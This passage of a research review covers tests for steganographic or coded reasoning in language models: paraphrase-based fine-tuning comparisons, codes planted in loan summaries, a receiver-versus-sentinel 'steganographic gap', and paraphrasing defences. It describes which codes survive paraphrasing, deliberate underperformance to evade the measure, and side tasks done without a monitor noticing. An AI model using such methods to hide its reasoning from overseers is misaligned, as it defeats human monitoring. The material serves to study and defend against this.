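Lanham and colleagues had applied the paraphrase test to ordinary chains of thought earlier in 2023, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They replaced a model's reasoning with a paraphrase and checked whether its answer changed. Roger and Greenblatt summarise the result as showing that models were not sensitive to the exact phrasing when they solved maths and logic problems. Those models are therefore unlikely to have used a code in their wording, but today's reasoning models have gone through far more reinforcement learning, which has given them more opportunity to develop one.

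The effect of swapping the text is also harder to interpret in a reasoning model, because unfamiliar text may distract the model. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger (2025) found that asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, reduced its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7 percent.

Roger therefore used training instead. He took 10,000 correct solutions to maths problems, including the reasoning, from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. Each copy writes its own reasoning from start to finish, so neither has to continue a text written in a different style. If the original reasoning had relied on a code that the paraphraser destroyed, the copy trained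 on paraphrases should do worse.

The two copies were very close in how often they solved a MATH problem at the first attempt. In the discussion of the post, Roger estimated how much a code could still contribute. Let $g$ be the gap between the copies and $r$ the share of the code that paraphrasing destroys. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, the code contributes at most

$$\frac{g}{r}$$

Roger would be very surprised if the paraphrases had broken less than 20 percent of any link between wording and reasoning. With $r = 0.2$, he estimated that a code could contribute about 7 percentage points, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points. By comparison, the model gains more than 50 points from reasoning before it answers. A gap of 5 points would worry him much more, because by the same calculation a code could contribute 25 points. He calls the calculation a rough sketch, because a small amount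 of readable reasoning might provide most of the gain.

Several variations gave similar results. Copies of four weaker base models did about equally well with original and paraphrased reasoning. Paraphrasing the text in separate chunks made the results slightly worse, but the comparison was not quite fair because Roger had not removed paraphrases whose length differed greatly from the original. A model that learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before it answered did poorly, so the reasoning must do more than provide extra token positions.

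Anthropic has since used this method to check models before release, and reports the results in its *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths transcripts | 10,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| Paraphraser | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Test problems | MATH | AIME 2025 | internal maths benchmark |
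| Effect of paraphrasing | about 1.4 points | very similar scores | very similar scores |

Anthropic concludes that most of the information Opus 4.6 uses from its reasoning on maths tasks is probably understandable to people. The reasoning came from a version before the final one, but most of the reinforcement learning was already complete, and Anthropic expects that any coded reasoning would emerge gradually.

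The test could have missed a small effect. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, and Anthropic sampled 16 solutions to each. Chance alone could shift the difference between the two copies by up to about 6 points, more than the gap that would worry Roger. All three tests also cover only mathematics. In Roger's test the model had plenty of room to reason, so it had little need to compress its thoughts into a code.

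A model can do well on this test and still leave relevant information out of its reasoning, because paraphrasing can't reveal omissions. Anthropic gives the same warning about Mythos Preview. Anthropic also runs tests in which a model must carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning in 26 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

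### What each outcome would mean

If both copies do equally well, there may have been no code that mattered. But the paraphraser may have preserved the code along with the meaning, so that both copies learned it. Or the base model may have failed to learn the code from about 10,000 examples, so neither copy used it even though the original model did.

If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have destroyed a code. It may also have removed a necessary step or written in a style that is harder to learn. Roger's published examples include such changes. In one, Claude wrote "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation", but the paraphrase begins with "This is wrong", although the computation was right.

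In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) object to the test mainly because of this ambiguity. They checked how well paraphrasing removes known codes, using summaries of invented loan applications. In their data, the applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, always determines whether the loan is approved, while the finances alone predict the decision only about 70 percent of the time. They fine-tuned a model to write summaries that encode the nationality without mentioning it, and to predict the decision from such a summary in a separate run.

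They tried six codes. Without paraphrasing, the model always predicted the decision correctly. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, after a mild and an aggressive paraphrase. Guessing would give 50.

| What depends on the nationality | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in upper or lower case | 100 | 61 |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96 | 74 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84 | 38 |
| Active or passive sentences | 50 | 52 |
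| Neutral summary, or sceptical one with invented risk categories | 100 | 95 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100 | 100 |

The mild instructions, adapted from Roger's, fully removed only the code based on active and passive sentences. The aggressive instructions, which told the paraphraser to disrupt every hidden channel, weakened all four codes in the formatting and wording. Neither set of instructions weakened the last two codes much, because a paraphraser that preserves the meaning of a text also preserves any message contained in that meaning. Dingeto's false words in descriptions of hidden states pose the same problem.

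The aggressive paraphraser also lost precision. A judge model found the content intact in 97 percent of the mild paraphrases but only 84 percent of the aggressive ones. "$11,457" became "more than $11,000", annual expenses became monthly expenses of the same amount, and 12 years became "a decade and a half". Anwar and colleagues found that, on summaries without a code, aggressive paraphrasing raised accuracy from 71 to 74 percent for loans that should be approved and lowered it from 67 to 59 percent for loans that should be rejected. The vaguer text had lost some of the warning signs, so a fall in performance could easily have been mistaken for the effect of breaking a code.

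This weakens the Claude results but doesn't overturn them. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed the instructions so that the paraphraser copied fewer long passages. A loan summary also leaves more room for slanted descriptions than a calculation does. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they planted simple codes by fine-tuning, and that codes which arise in reinforcement learning may be messier and easier to break. The Claude tests are reasonable evidence against codes in the formatting or wording of mathematical reasoning, but they have little bearing on codes in its meaning. Roger worries more about codes in meaning, though he guesses that current models use them as little as the other kind.

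### Comparing two readers

As an alternative, Anwar and colleagues measure how useful a text is to two different readers. The receiver is the model suspected of using a code. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task with and without the text. If $U(x)$ is a reader's success rate on task $x$ alone and $U(x,z)$ its success rate with the text $z$ as well, then

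$$I = U(x,z) - U(x), \qquad \Delta = I_{\text{receiver}} - I_{\text{sentinel}}$$

$\Delta$ is the steganographic gap. Dividing it by $I_{\text{receiver}}$ gives the normalised gap, the share of the text's benefit that only the receiver gets. This approach requires neither a paraphrase nor a sample of text known to be free of codes.

In one experiment, models tracked a coin through a series of flips. One model reasoned in plain words, and another had learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The normalised gap was 0.92 with the third model as receiver and the plain model as sentinel, and about zero when the same model played both roles. When a sentinel had more time to reason about the text, it worked out the meaning of the code words more often and the gap shrank.

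On the loan summaries, the receiver did 27 to 52 percentage points better, depending on the code, than a sentinel that had learned from ordinary summaries. The measure therefore detected the two codes that survived both paraphrasers.

A gap can also arise without a code. With upper- and lower-case headings, the sentinel was right only 48 percent of the time, partly because the summaries were longer and more analytical than those it had encountered before. Rewriting them in its own style before judging them raised its accuracy to 65 percent and reduced the gap from 52 to about 35 points. The gap becomes negative if a weak sentinel benefits more from readable reasoning than a strong receiver does, which may happen.

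The result depends on which model is used as the sentinel. In another version of the loan task, a model learned to describe applicants positively or negatively according to their nationality. The sentinel was the same model before this training, and it predicted decisions just as well from the tone, so there was no positive gap. But the similar code in the last row of the table produced a gap of 28 points with a sentinel trained on ordinary summaries. Any reader can see that a summary is unfavourable, but may not know how much weight to give its tone.

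The choice of task matters just as much. Anwar and colleagues enciphered reasoning about maths problems with ROT-13 but left the digits unchanged. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to find the answer, because the sentinel could still use the numbers. It rose sharply when the task was to detect remarks about being tested, which the cipher had made unreadable. An auditor who tests only the answer-finding task would miss such a code.

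A model could also evade the measure by deliberately performing badly as the receiver. The paraphrase test is easier to run when nobody knows what a code might contain, since it needs no separate task. The two-reader method is more useful when an auditor suspects something specific, such as a hidden instruction to sabotage a program, and can check whether each reader finds it.

### Paraphrasing while the model runs or trains

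Roger and Greenblatt calculated in 2023 that using GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4's output as a defence would add only 5 percent to the price. It would add 50 percent to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5-Turbo would have to write everything a second time and was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

How much paraphrasing reduces quality depends on the task. For maths problems, the paraphraser that also saw the question kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo, and did better than having the weaker model write new reasoning around GPT-4's final answer. For general instructions, paraphrasing reduced the quality score by 8 percent. Roger and Greenblatt expect larger losses where the exact wording matters, as in poetry. A trusted paraphraser is also likely to garble more of the reasoning when the model is much more capable than it is.

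Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that information carried by the pattern of reasoning can survive ordinary paraphrasing, but paraphrasing that targets a known pattern can remove much of that information.

A paraphraser can also make a code readable instead of erasing it. Anwar and colleagues trained one on the coin task, rewarding it for narrowing the gap between how useful the text was to the receiver and to the sentinel, and penalising it for changing the receiver's answer. The text became more useful to the sentinel and no less useful to the receiver. This is better for a monitor than erasing the code, but the training requires a receiver and a sentinel, so the method doesn't work on a code that nobody has yet elicited.

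Training Claude to solve problems while a paraphraser keeps rewriting its reasoning, as a commenter on Roger's post suggested, could reduce the distraction that Roger observed. Roger saw a risk that the model would learn a version of the code that survives paraphrasing. West and colleagues proposed a related method, tandem training, in 2025. During reinforcement learning, a weaker model occasionally writes some of the tokens, so the stronger model has to reason in a way that the weaker one can continue. According to Anwar and colleagues, this lowers the stronger model's performance but leaves it above the weaker model's.

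Training on paraphrases may also give a student model traits of the paraphraser, which is itself a language model. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn’t Have to Say It like That*, study this kind of subliminal learning from faithful paraphrases. A developer who paraphrases reasoning to remove one hidden influence should therefore also check for traits of the paraphraser.

### Replacing a hidden state with its word

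Hidden states allow a similar test. A researcher decodes a latent token into its top word and feeds the model the embedding of that word in place of the state:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; e_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\,\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h)\big)_i$$

In a Coconut model, this amounts to ordinary text generation in which the model always picks the most likely token. The embedding keeps the word and discards everything else in the state. If the model uses the state only as that word, its answer shouldn't change.

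An unchanged answer is ambiguous here too, because the model may not use the state at all. In the crossword problem, the researcher should also insert the embedding of "50" where the state decodes to "30" and check whether the answer rises by 20.

A wrong answer after inserting the embedding of "30" could mean that the original state held more than the word. It could also occur because a Coconut model has learned to receive raw hidden states in its latent phase and may react badly to an embedding. Brief fine-tuning with embeddings could help separate the two explanations. A less disruptive method is to insert a state that also decodes to "30" but comes from another problem, which changes whatever else the state holds without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

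Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the direct replacement to QwQ-32B's token mixtures, but these mixtures contained little besides their top token. The experiment that averaged latent vectors in the CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B was closer to the gentler method.

No published study seems to have replaced the raw latent tokens of Coconut or CODI with the embeddings of their decoded words. Such a study would need to replace all the latent tokens in a problem at once as well as one at a time, because when only one is replaced, the model could still get the missing information from the others.
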